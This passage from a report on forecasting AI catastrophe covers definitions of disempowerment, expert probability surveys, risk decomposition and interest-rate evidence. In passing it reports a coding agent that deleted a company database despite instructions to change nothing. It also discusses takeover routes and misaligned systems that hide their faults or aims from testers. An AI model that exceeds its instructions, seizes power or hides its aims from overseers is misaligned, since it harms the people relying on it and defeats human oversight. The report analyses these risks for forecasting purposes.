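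Irreversible collapse has no separate row in the table. It fits under permanent disempowerment because survivors who can never rebuild have lost power over their future, but a forecaster who also estimates the economic loss may want to separate the two. Permanence is the hardest part of the definition to verify. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a failure to recover by a given date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible, and that a claim of permanence requires evidence of what would prevent recovery.

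Giving AI a great deal of power doesn't necessarily disempower people either, since they might choose to hand over decisions and keep the ability to take them back. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, and noted that some participants might not regard this as bad. McCaslin and colleagues asked about events that are easier to observe, including whether, by 2030, AI systems in any country will have done at least one of several things, such as keeping 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election or freezing the assets of 1% of the population for more than a year. People could recover from either, so these are warning signs of disempowerment, and forecasters still need to judge whether the loss of power would be permanent.

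### Sudden and gradual routes

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to existential catastrophe. The decisive route is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing power, that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. On the accumulative route, smaller disruptions gradually weaken institutions, markets and trust, until an event that society could once have absorbed triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover. Sienicki and Sienicki add a gradual route without a collapse, in which people delegate one decision after another to AI because it seems to decide better. Each step looks reasonable, but eventually nobody can reverse the arrangement. The routes can also combine, as in the UK government's Take-Off scenario, where a system that people already depend on might later seize more power.

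Unlike a decisive event, gradual disempowerment may not have a date. The forecaster has to choose one, perhaps the first year in which people could no longer have taken back control, and observers may disagree about it by a decade. In an accumulative catastrophe, the trigger might be an ordinary banking crisis, and people could easily blame the crisis and overlook the years of damage before it.

### Degrees of loss of control

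Official documents often refer to "loss of control", which sounds like disempowerment but can mean much less. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies the term to risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report* reserves it for systems that operate outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the safety organisation Apollo Research, give the example of a coding system that wiped a company's database despite instructions to change nothing. Loss of control has already happened if the EU wording is read literally, but not under the report's definition. Stix and colleagues doubt that the EU meant to include such small incidents, but a forecaster who asked about "loss of control" without defining it could get answers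 based on either definition.

Stix and colleagues propose three degrees:

- **Deviation** does some harm but is easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** does great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would.

They draw the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in damage, an inflation-adjusted threshold that US agencies used for cyberattacks on data. An incident that cost $20 billion and killed nobody would be a bounded loss of control but would count as "no catastrophe" in the table of five outcomes. They looked for a numerical definition of existential catastrophe and found none, apparently missing the one by Rosenberg and colleagues. They also left out disempowerment because its nature is uncertain, although it is the most literal case of losing control.

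Another weakness of their scale is that it uses the same estimate of economic cost to measure both how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop. It therefore can't distinguish a very expensive disaster that ends quickly from a cheaper one that nobody can stop.

### When AI counts as the cause

Thresholds for deaths and damage don't define what it means for AI to cause them. For example, a billion people might die because a person asks an AI system to design a pathogen and then releases it. They might also die in a war between two nuclear powers that starts because AI has sped up military decisions so much that nobody has time to negotiate. Or an AI system might kill them because they stand in the way of its own aims.

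Rosenberg and colleagues treated AI as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of researchers believed the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developments after 2022. They illustrated this test with smaller disasters. AI drones in the war in Ukraine would not count, since similar violence could plausibly have happened without them, but a terrorist's bioweapon would count if AI had made it much more dangerous.

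McCaslin and colleagues counted an extinction as caused by AI only if it would have been impossible, or extremely unlikely, "but for" the substantial involvement of AI within the previous year. Read literally, this excludes extinction from a pathogen that someone designs with AI and stores for two years before releasing it. It could also exclude much of Kasirzadeh's accumulative route, in which AI may do most of its damage long before the final collapse.

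A forecaster who cares about misaligned AI needs a narrower test, namely whether the disaster depended on a misaligned system. The table below shows the result of each test for the three examples.

| | AI was necessary | AI was necessary and involved within the past year | Misaligned AI was necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person releases an AI-designed pathogen | Included | Included if the person used AI within the past year | Excluded |
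| AI speeds up a war | Included if slower decisions would have prevented the war | Included on the same condition | Excluded if the systems did what commanders wanted |
| AI acts on its own aims | Included | Included if it acted within the past year | Included |

Forecasters have to separate misuse from misalignment because misuse may account for much of the total risk, and counting it as misalignment would overstate the danger from uncontrolled AI. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* gives separate estimates for catastrophes with and without a loss of control, and its total is nearly three times its figure for loss of control alone. The two risks also need different remedies, since restricting who can use a model helps against terrorists but not against a model that nobody can control.

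Attributing a catastrophe to AI in general will also become less informative as AI use spreads. Some forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. Others thought that the dangers unrelated to AI were substantial. If every army uses AI in 2045, every war will involve it, and no panel could reliably judge what would have happened if AI had stopped developing in 2022.

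Some cases are hard to classify as misuse or misalignment. A misaligned system might persuade a person to release a pathogen on its behalf. Stix and colleagues point out that a system can also malfunction. For example, a warning system with no aims of its own could start a war by mistaking a flock of birds for missiles. A workable rule is to attribute an event to misaligned AI if it would not have reached the threshold without an AI system pursuing an aim that neither its developer nor its user wanted. This rule covers the pathogen release but not the false missile warning. The forecaster can then give misuse and malfunction separate probabilities.

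### Testing a definition

McCaslin and colleagues wanted questions whose wording left no room for dispute about the answer. One way to test a question is to ask whether a stranger with all the records and no opinion about AI could answer it at its deadline. The stranger would need to know what to count and over what period, how to decide whether AI was the cause, and whose judgement to accept if the records conflict.

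The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will AI cause a major catastrophic event that kills millions of people* (2025) fails this test. It covered the next ten years but closed after one month, and its description was just a link to a news article. A stranger reading it could not tell whether the deaths had to happen at once, whether a terrorist who used AI would count, or who would decide in 2035. One commenter suggested asking what percentage of human-caused catastrophes global AI regulations would be designed to prevent by 2030, but that question is about a different subject and would be hardly easier to settle.

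A repaired version might read:

> Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2036, will an event kill at least 2 million people within twelve months? The event counts only if it would not have killed that many without an AI system pursuing an aim that neither its developer nor its user wanted. The number of deaths will come from World Health Organization estimates. By the end of 2037, a panel of seven people, chosen before the question opens, will decide the cause by a majority of at least five.

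The stranger could now answer in most cases. But a system that hid its aims might leave no evidence, and the panel would then answer "no" after a real disaster. A companion question about 2 million deaths from AI of any kind would catch some of these cases, because the panel would only have to agree that the deaths would not have happened without AI. Neither question would cover a takeover that killed nobody, so disempowerment needs its own question, perhaps about whether governments can still shut down the AI systems they depend on.

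## Getting a probability from experts

Forecasters usually estimate the probability of a disaster by counting how often it has happened. An insurer estimates the chance of a house fire by dividing the number of fires in a year by the number of houses. Nobody can do this for an AI catastrophe, because none has happened and capable AI is only a few years old. Four years without a catastrophe would rule out, with 95% confidence, only annual probabilities above about 53%. Counting all 300,000 years of human history would lower that limit to 0.001%, but AI didn't exist in nearly all of those years. The result depends almost entirely on which years the forecaster counts.

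Researchers can instead ask people for a probability. In a survey, they collect one round of answers, usually from many people who spend little time on each question. In a forecasting panel, they repeatedly ask the same people questions with deadlines, and they can check the answers to the short-term questions within a few years. A forecaster can also break the catastrophe into steps, estimate a probability for each step and multiply them.

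### What a forecasting panel expected in 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe, in which more than 10% of people die within five years. Panellists answered separately for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The median experts gave these probabilities:

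| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In these forecasts, rapid progress makes a catastrophe five times as likely by 2050 and about twelve times as likely by 2030. Optimists and pessimists alike wrote that speed leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, and some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. The probabilities therefore already allow for some precautions. The 1% is a poor argument that precautions are unnecessary, because it may depend on them.

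The panellists also estimated the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause, including war and natural pandemics. With rapid AI progress, the median expert put it at 15% by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%.

The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a much smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event, by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. If such an event happens at all, both experts and superforecasters gave it an even chance of coming by 2035 and a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031. For the experts, that implies an overall chance of about 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031. They most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from AI errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military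 systems.

### More worried groups and older surveys

Specialists in AI safety give much higher figures. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in the field asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent human disempowerment was before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more.

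The summit organisers did not limit their question to AI. One respondent attributed most of the probability to the consequences of technological progress, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Another put the probability of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was quite likely and not necessarily bad. The LEAP question counts a disaster that kills a billion people even if the rest recover, whereas the summit question does not. The LEAP question also excludes a takeover in which nobody dies.

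Many of the estimates still cited come from two older studies. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, superforecasters and subject experts forecast a range of disasters and wrote out their reasons. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues. The table below shows the median answers from both studies alongside the newer ones.

| Who answered | When | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
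|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, assuming slow progress | 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 2% |
| LEAP experts, assuming rapid progress | 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 10% |
| AI safety leaders | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | None | 5% |
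| Tournament's AI experts | 2022 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 12% |
| Tournament's AI experts | 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament's superforecasters | 2022 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 2.13% |
| Tournament's superforecasters | 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 2100 | 0.38% |

LEAP is the closest thing to a successor to the tournament because it uses the same threshold for a catastrophe. The tournament's AI experts gave a catastrophe a 12% chance by 2100 without assuming any particular pace of progress. LEAP's experts gave a lower probability even when assuming rapid progress. But the tournament had only 30 AI experts and LEAP recruits from a wider range of fields, so the difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

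AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey that may be this later edition. A quarter of its respondents put the probability of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, the median was 10%, and a quarter said 25% or more. If it is the same survey, the median doubled in about a year.

### Why the estimates differ so much

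Much of the spread in these estimates comes from who answers. After the 2023 survey, researchers asked the audience at a public Harvard University event an almost identical question. The average answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to self-selection, since people who attend an event about AI risk are likely to be worried about it already. The summit has the same problem, because people who think the danger is negligible rarely become leaders in AI safety.

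AI Impacts tried to limit selection bias in its 2023 survey. Its staff wrote to about 20,000 researchers, described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and paid people to take part. About 15% responded. The staff then looked separately at respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, so the result did not come just from people already worried about AI. But because people who had thought little about the subject gave the same median estimate as respondents overall, the survey is weak evidence of how large the risk is, though good evidence of how widespread the concern is.

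Some of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited made similar objections. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risk carefully. He had declined to take part because many questions seemed to him to take the doomers' perspective, and some required respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because nobody had specified how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face noted that the survey omitted the main conferences on AI ethics. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it was worth finding out, in at least one survey, whether AI researchers were concerned.

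#### Wording

AI Impacts randomly assigned its respondents different versions of the extinction question. The median answer was 5% among researchers asked about extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances" in general, and 10% among those asked about the same outcome from a human inability to control advanced AI. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to that outcome, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. A forecaster therefore can't estimate the risk from misuse by subtracting the second median from the first, because the result would be negative.

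Two panels' estimates can differ because the panels use different thresholds, but sometimes the panels also disagree about the risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Westerman and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. According to the University of Queensland (2026), the experts thought that 18 of the 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe within five years if nobody acted to reduce them. The threshold for a catastrophe was a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would exceed 85%.

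The risks surely overlap, which lowers that figure. Even so, LEAP's experts gave only about a 16% chance that a single event would cause $100 billion in damage or just 50 deaths by 2031. Part of the difference may come from the words "single event", because millions of small frauds could add up to $100 billion in losses. Part comes from the assumption that nobody acts, since the number of risks above 10% fell from 18 to five with practical countermeasures.

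Statements by individuals are even harder to compare. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, lists two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If the hazard rate is constant, Hubinger's figure is at least 1% a year and Williams's is about 33% a year. Irving's can't be converted to an annual rate without a date.

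Estimates also change as people repeat them. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the same estimate as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

#### Mean or median

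The AI researchers' mean in 2023 was more than three times their median, because a minority gave very high answers. Suppose five experts answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 60%. The median is 5% and the mean is 15.2%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean, which multiplies the five answers and takes the fifth root. Here it gives 3.1%, which is below the median because the lowest answer is many times smaller than the others.

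The choice between the mean and the median depends on what the forecaster believes about the experts. The mean is the correct probability to multiply by a loss if each expert is equally likely to be right, but the median is safer if the highest answers come from people who misread the question or wanted to make a point. The choice matters a lot because experts disagree extremely widely on this subject. In the 2022 tournament, even excluding everyone who answered zero, the middle 90% of answers on extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

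#### Small numbers

People who are unsure tend to pick round numbers, and the smallest round number above zero on a scale from 0 to 100 is 1. AI Impacts describes a 2023 experiment by Karger and others in which respondents saw examples of unlikely events, such as the one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those from people who answered in per cent.

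A discrepancy that large suggests that some people have no stable probability in mind. AI Impacts doubts that the discrepancy undermines its own survey. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million would naturally enter 0% or 1%, not 5%, and many respondents gave answers well above 5%, which are hard to explain as rounding. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher answers than the rest. If they really believed the chance was tiny, more thought should have led them to smaller numbers. As far as AI Impacts knows, nobody has repeated the experiment. The danger of such a discrepancy is greatest for questions such as LEAP's on slow progress, where the median answer of 0.08% by 2030 is well below the smallest whole percentage.

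### Breaking the catastrophe into steps

Asking experts about each step that could lead to extinction reveals reasoning that a single question would leave hidden. The invented example below covers one route to catastrophe by 2050. Each probability assumes that the steps above it have happened.

| Step | Optimist | Middle view | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers build AI that could overpower humanity | 30% | 50% | 70% |
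| At least one such system is seriously misaligned | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| People fail to notice or stop it in time | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| People permanently lose control or die out | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| All four steps happen | 0.5% | 2.3% | 12.3% |

The optimist and the pessimist stay within 20 percentage points of the middle view in every row, but their final answers differ by a factor of about 25 because multiplying the probabilities compounds these small disagreements. The table shows where the two disagree, which their final answers alone would not. If they learned that testers reliably catch misaligned systems, both would know which row to change.

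Multiplying steps can also produce answers that are too low. People easily forget that each probability must assume the earlier steps have happened. Suppose testers miss serious faults in 5% of ordinary systems. A misaligned system might hide its faults, so the right figure for the third row could be 30%. Using 5% would cut the middle view from 2.3% to 0.4%. The table also covers only one route. A forecaster who thinks people might gradually hand over control without any system escaping needs to estimate the probability of that route separately and add it, without counting the same future twice.

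### From two scenarios to one probability

LEAP's catastrophe question can be turned into a calculation with two steps, the pace of AI progress and the risk at that pace. It needs a weight for each scenario. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists gave rapid progress an average probability of 14%. If every other future is as safe as slow progress, the chance of a global AI catastrophe by 2050 is:

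0.14 × 5% + 0.86 × 1% = 1.56%

This puts moderate progress, to which the economists gave 47.4%, in the safe group. If moderate progress is instead as dangerous as rapid progress, the chance is:

(0.14 + 0.474) × 5% + 0.386 × 1% ≈ 3.5%

The answer lies between these two numbers if the risk from moderate progress lies between the other two risks.

As a partial check, the Forecasting Research Institute also gives the experts' overall probability of an AI catastrophe, without specifying a scenario, which is 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The 2% falls inside the range from 1.56% to 3.5%, and the same calculation for 2030 gives a range from 0.2% to 0.6%, which contains the 0.3%. With the economists' weights, the 2% implies a risk of just under 2% by 2050 if progress is moderate, which is much closer to the figure for slow progress than to the one for rapid progress.

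#### What is wrong with the calculation

The calculation combines average weights from economists with median risks from LEAP's broader group of experts, so the result is not any particular person's opinion. Karger and colleagues also report scenario weights from a February 2026 wave of LEAP. The median weights were 23.7% for slow progress, 50.2% for moderate and 20% for rapid. They add up to only 94% because medians taken separately for each answer need not total 100%. With these weights scaled up to 100%, the calculation gives a chance of a catastrophe by 2050 of between 1.9% and 4.0%.

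Even when both numbers come from one panel, multiplying their averages can misstate the panel's average probability of catastrophe from rapid progress, because people who expect rapid progress may also think it more dangerous. Suppose one expert gives rapid progress a 30% chance and a 9% risk of catastrophe if it happens, and another gives 10% and 1%. Multiplying the averages gives 20% × 5% = 1%. Multiplying each expert's own numbers first gives 2.7% and 0.1%, which average 1.4%. Researchers who have the individual answers should therefore do the calculation for each person before combining the results.

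The scenario weights may not be the experts' own probabilities for each scenario. A critic who writes as titotal pointed out that LEAP's first report gave the average expert's chance of rapid progress as 23%, but the organisers had asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of progress. Suppose an expert believed rapid progress had a 23% chance, and thought the panel would choose "rapid" 90% of the time if it happened and 20% of the time if it didn't. That expert would expect the panel to choose "rapid" with a probability of 36%. The institute corrected its wording but defended asking about the panel's verdict because researchers can later score such forecasts.

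Karger and colleagues also asked which scenario a panel of experts would choose. If the economists thought the panel had a 10% chance of being wrong whether or not progress was rapid, their 14% would mean that they gave rapid progress only a 5% chance. The lower estimate of catastrophe would then fall from 1.56% to 1.2%.

The age of the weights is a reason to adjust them in the opposite direction. The economists answered between October 2025 and February 2026, and expectations have risen since LEAP began. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panellists revisited a question from nine months earlier about how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale that runs up to 10 for events like the rise of humans. The average score among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and among superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89.

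The same panellists predicted the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that any AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey wave closed, the testing organisation METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. A forecaster who now thinks rapid progress is as likely as not would get a probability of at least 3% by 2050.

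The result cannot exceed 5% under any choice of weights, because 5% is the median expert's estimate of the risk if rapid progress is certain. Even by 2100, that estimate is only 10%, well below the safety leaders' median of 25%. Differences in wording explain some of the gap, especially the inclusion of disempowerment without mass death. The rest must come from disagreement about what very capable AI would do to people, not about the pace of AI progress up to 2030, so better forecasts of capability would not settle it.

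The LEAP question also counts misuse. In the estimates cited in the section on definitions, the total risk is nearly three times the risk from loss of control. If the same ratio applies here, misaligned AI would account for roughly 0.5% to 1.2% by 2050, though the ratio comes from a single source and is weak evidence for that range.

#### Converting to a hazard rate

Growth models usually need a probability per year. If the hazard rate is constant, a probability p over T years corresponds to an annual rate of:

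h = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/T)

Over the 24.5 years from mid-2026 to the end of 2050, a probability of 1.56% works out to an average of 0.064% a year, or about one in 1,600. A probability of 3.5% works out to 0.14% a year, or about one in 700.

LEAP's experts did not think that the rate was constant. Their medians for 2030, 2050 and 2100 imply these average rates, counting each deadline as the end of the year:

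| AI progress | Mid-2026 to 2030 | 2031 to 2050 | 2051 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.02% a year | 0.05% a year | 0.02% a year |
| Rapid | 0.22% a year | 0.21% a year | 0.11% a year |

With rapid progress, the danger begins at once and halves after 2050, perhaps because people who have survived that long with very capable AI will probably have learned to control it. With slow progress, it peaks in the 2030s and 2040s. Someone forecasting only the next few years should therefore use the 2030 figures rather than spread the 2050 figures evenly across the years. The later rates are less reliable because they depend on the difference between two round numbers. If the experts had said 12% instead of 10% for 2100, the rate after 2050 under rapid progress would be 0.15%.

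### Asking AI systems

Researchers have started to put the same questions to AI models. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a public dashboard on which a group of leading language models forecasts disasters. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that the models gave AI less than a 0.5% chance of killing roughly a billion people by 2030 and less than a 5% chance by 2050. These figures are compatible with the LEAP experts' 0.3% and 2%. The models put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%.

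AI forecasters have a good record on ordinary questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the best of them now equal or beat top human forecasters. Alexander also writes that researchers still need to test their ability to make conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash. An estimate of the risk of catastrophe under rapid AI progress is also a conditional forecast.

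A language model may also agree with experts only because their answers were in its training data. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the 2023 survey's question to 241 models from 33 developers. Kauk warns that the models' 10% estimate is not an independent judgement, since it probably reflects published polls and other training data, as well as developers' choices in aligning the models. Adding hundreds of models to a survey of experts could therefore count existing opinions again as if they were new evidence.

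### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not rely on any of these probabilities. They first made the case in 2024 and republished it with a new preface in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), because they thought that p(doom) was influencing public debate more than ever and that the estimates had become no more rigorous.

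Narayanan and Kapoor argue that because most published probabilities come from a tested method, readers assume a number is better supported than a vague opinion. They say that everyone would ask for evidence if two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, but that people have forgotten to ask for it about AI, where the number may be only a guess. They write that p(doom) serves to "launder vague intuitions" through a facade of quantification.

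Narayanan and Kapoor add an argument about political legitimacy. Unlike someone betting on a horse race, a government that restricts what people may do has to justify itself to them. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a forecaster can't explain how they arrived at a probability of 10%, a minister who acts on it can't explain the policy either, and this matters more when the policy imposes a greater burden.

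Their latest position is that quantitative forecasts are generally good, and Narayanan advises LEAP, which he considers extremely valuable. But they want policymakers to understand that a probability of AI extinction, unlike almost every other forecast policymakers see, comes from no validated model or method. They also think the culture around p(doom) harms AI safety by centring it on superintelligence and extinction. They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone or expect safety advocates to stop using probabilities.

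Some people who publish such numbers accept much of this. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable", according to Harford, but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. AI Impacts says there is little reason to think its respondents' forecasts are highly reliable, but defends collecting them for two reasons. First, the surveys disproved an earlier claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction. Second, governments have to guess anyway, because a decision to speed up or regulate a technology depends on an assumption about its dangers. When there is no trustworthy model, AI Impacts prefers the stated guesses of many informed people to whatever the decision-maker silently assumes.

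The reply that guessing is unavoidable is strong against anyone who treats the absence of a good estimate as an estimate of zero, because there is no validated method for leaving catastrophe out of a growth forecast either. It is weaker against the argument from legitimacy, because Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that restricting people requires a better justification than leaving them alone. Whether that holds when inaction might kill people who never agreed to the risk is a question of political philosophy that surveys can't settle.

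Some decisions need a more precise probability than others. One reader of Hanania's article argued that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for much the same policy, which is to reduce the risk by several orders of magnitude. The disagreement between LEAP's experts and the safety leaders hardly matters for that decision, but a finance ministry that wants to subtract an expected loss from its growth forecast would get a loss several times larger with one group's number than with the other's.

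Researchers could also improve the evidence. Dietterich wants funding for careful assessments of each risk instead of more polls. Harford sees an advantage in forecasting smaller disasters alongside the largest ones, because people can observe the smaller ones and may learn something about the largest from them. The outcome of LEAP's question about 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage could show by the early 2030s whether its experts expected too much or too little harm. But the experts were mostly thinking of infrastructure errors and cyberattacks, and forecasting those well would not prove that they could judge the chance of a misaligned system taking control.

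## Reading a probability from market prices

Investors lose money when they misjudge the future, whereas experts lose nothing by answering a survey carelessly, so economists often infer expectations from market prices. For example, they estimate expected inflation from the bond market. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) proposed using real interest rates to infer expectations about advanced AI in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (later retitled *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*). A real interest rate is the return on a loan after inflation. The US government pays one on its inflation-protected bonds (TIPS), whose payments rise with consumer prices.

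People who expect to be much richer in ten years, or to have died by then, have little reason to save today. If many people save less, borrowers must offer higher real interest rates to attract savings.

### The interest-rate rule

Suppose a person gives up $1 of spending today to buy a safe bond that pays 1 + r dollars next year, after inflation. Money next year is worth less to them than money now because they are impatient, because they may be richer by then and need it less, and because they may not be alive to spend it. Call impatience ρ, the growth of consumption g and the hazard rate of extinction h. Risk aversion (γ) determines how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. The person is just willing to buy the bond when:

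1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^γ / (1 − h)

For small values, this is close to:

r ≈ ρ + γg + h

If impatience is 1%, growth is 1% and γ is 1, the real rate is 2%, which Chow and colleagues consider close to the level in rich countries. Growth of 30% a year, their benchmark for transformative AI, would raise the real rate to about 31%.

The table below shows how much each belief would add to the real rate if all investors held it and γ were 1. The extinction probabilities come from estimates in the previous section, treated here as if they referred only to extinction.

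| What investors believe | Percentage points added to the real rate |
|---|---|
| 1.56% chance of extinction by the end of 2050 | 0.06 |
| 25% chance of extinction by 2100 | 0.4 |
| 10% chance of extinction within ten years | 1 |
| 70% chance of extinction within three years | About 50 |
| Growth of 3% a year instead of 2% | 1 |
| Growth of 10% a year instead of 2% | 8 |

Nobody could detect an effect of 0.06 points, because the real yield on ten-year TIPS rose by more than seven times as much between July and November 2026. A normal interest rate therefore doesn't rule out a small risk of extinction. A high rate is ambiguous too, since a one-point rise could mean either that investors fear a 10% chance of extinction within a decade or that they expect slightly faster growth.

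A boom is also hard to detect if investors think it unlikely. Suppose they all give a 14% chance to growth of 10% a year for the next 24 years, and otherwise expect 2%. Mean growth is then 3.1%, but the real rate on a 24-year bond rises by only 0.5 percentage points. People who had become that rich would value the bond's payment very little, so its price depends almost entirely on the 86% chance of 2% growth. A 14% chance of extinction over the same period would raise the rate by nearly as much, 0.6 points.

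Andrews and Farboodi (2026) point out in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that disasters people survive can push rates down rather than up. Survivors would be poor and would badly need the money from a safe bond, so people who fear such a disaster save more. Suppose investors see a 1% annual chance of extinction and another 1% chance of a disaster that halves everyone's consumption while bonds still pay. With γ at 1, the two effects cancel exactly, and the real rate would look normal even though investors saw a 2% annual chance of catastrophe.

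### Evidence that expectations move rates

To test the link with growth, Chow and colleagues collected real rates from inflation-linked bonds in 14 countries. For a larger sample, they took ordinary bond yields and subtracted expected inflation and an estimate of each government's default risk. The inflation forecasts came from Consensus Economics, which surveys professional forecasters about the next ten years in 89 countries.

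When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point, depending on the measure and the time span. The average was 0.53, which corresponds to a γ of about one half. At that value, a jump in expected growth from 2% to 10% would raise the real rate by about four points instead of eight.

A four-point change would still be easy to see, but the estimate comes mostly from small changes. Chow and colleagues dropped cases in which expected growth moved by more than half a point between surveys, because the data were noisy at such times. Changes in expected growth explained at most 10% of the changes in real rates, so other forces mattered far more. Chow and colleagues also wrote that growth expectations cause higher rates. They hoped to show this with a test based on patent announcements, but the test was unfinished in their 2023 draft.

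The evidence on how expecting extinction would affect saving is only indirect. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies may understate the effect of expecting extinction, because a person who expects to die can still save for their children. Evidence on shared dangers is thinner. Among 19 rich countries in the 1980s, those where people saw a greater risk of nuclear war tended to save less, but this evidence is only suggestive.

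### What rates did in 2026

Real rates have risen far above their pandemic lows. The yield on 30-year TIPS rose from −0.6% at the end of 2021 to 2.91% in July 2026 (Richter, 2026, *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction*). On 19 November, the US Treasury sold ten-year TIPS at a real yield of 2.903%, the highest at such an auction since July 2002 (*US-Inflationsanleihen*, 2026).

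In the podcast interview *Basil Halperin*, Benzell and Fradkin pressed Halperin on how he would respond to higher rates. He said that another percentage point would leave him "pretty surprised and interested". The ten-year real rate was then about 1.8%, and by November it had risen by slightly more than one percentage point.

Most commentators explain the rise in other ways. In May, Towfighi (2026), in *30-year US Treasury yield hits highest level in 19 years*, attributed it to inflation from the war with Iran and to government deficits. Expected inflation can't directly explain a high real yield, and investors at the November auction expected prices to rise by only about 2.15% a year. But inflation could still have raised the real yield indirectly, because current inflation was 3.8% and the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates to bring it down. Rogoff, in *Dollar Downgrade*, blames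 falling demand for long-dated US government debt.

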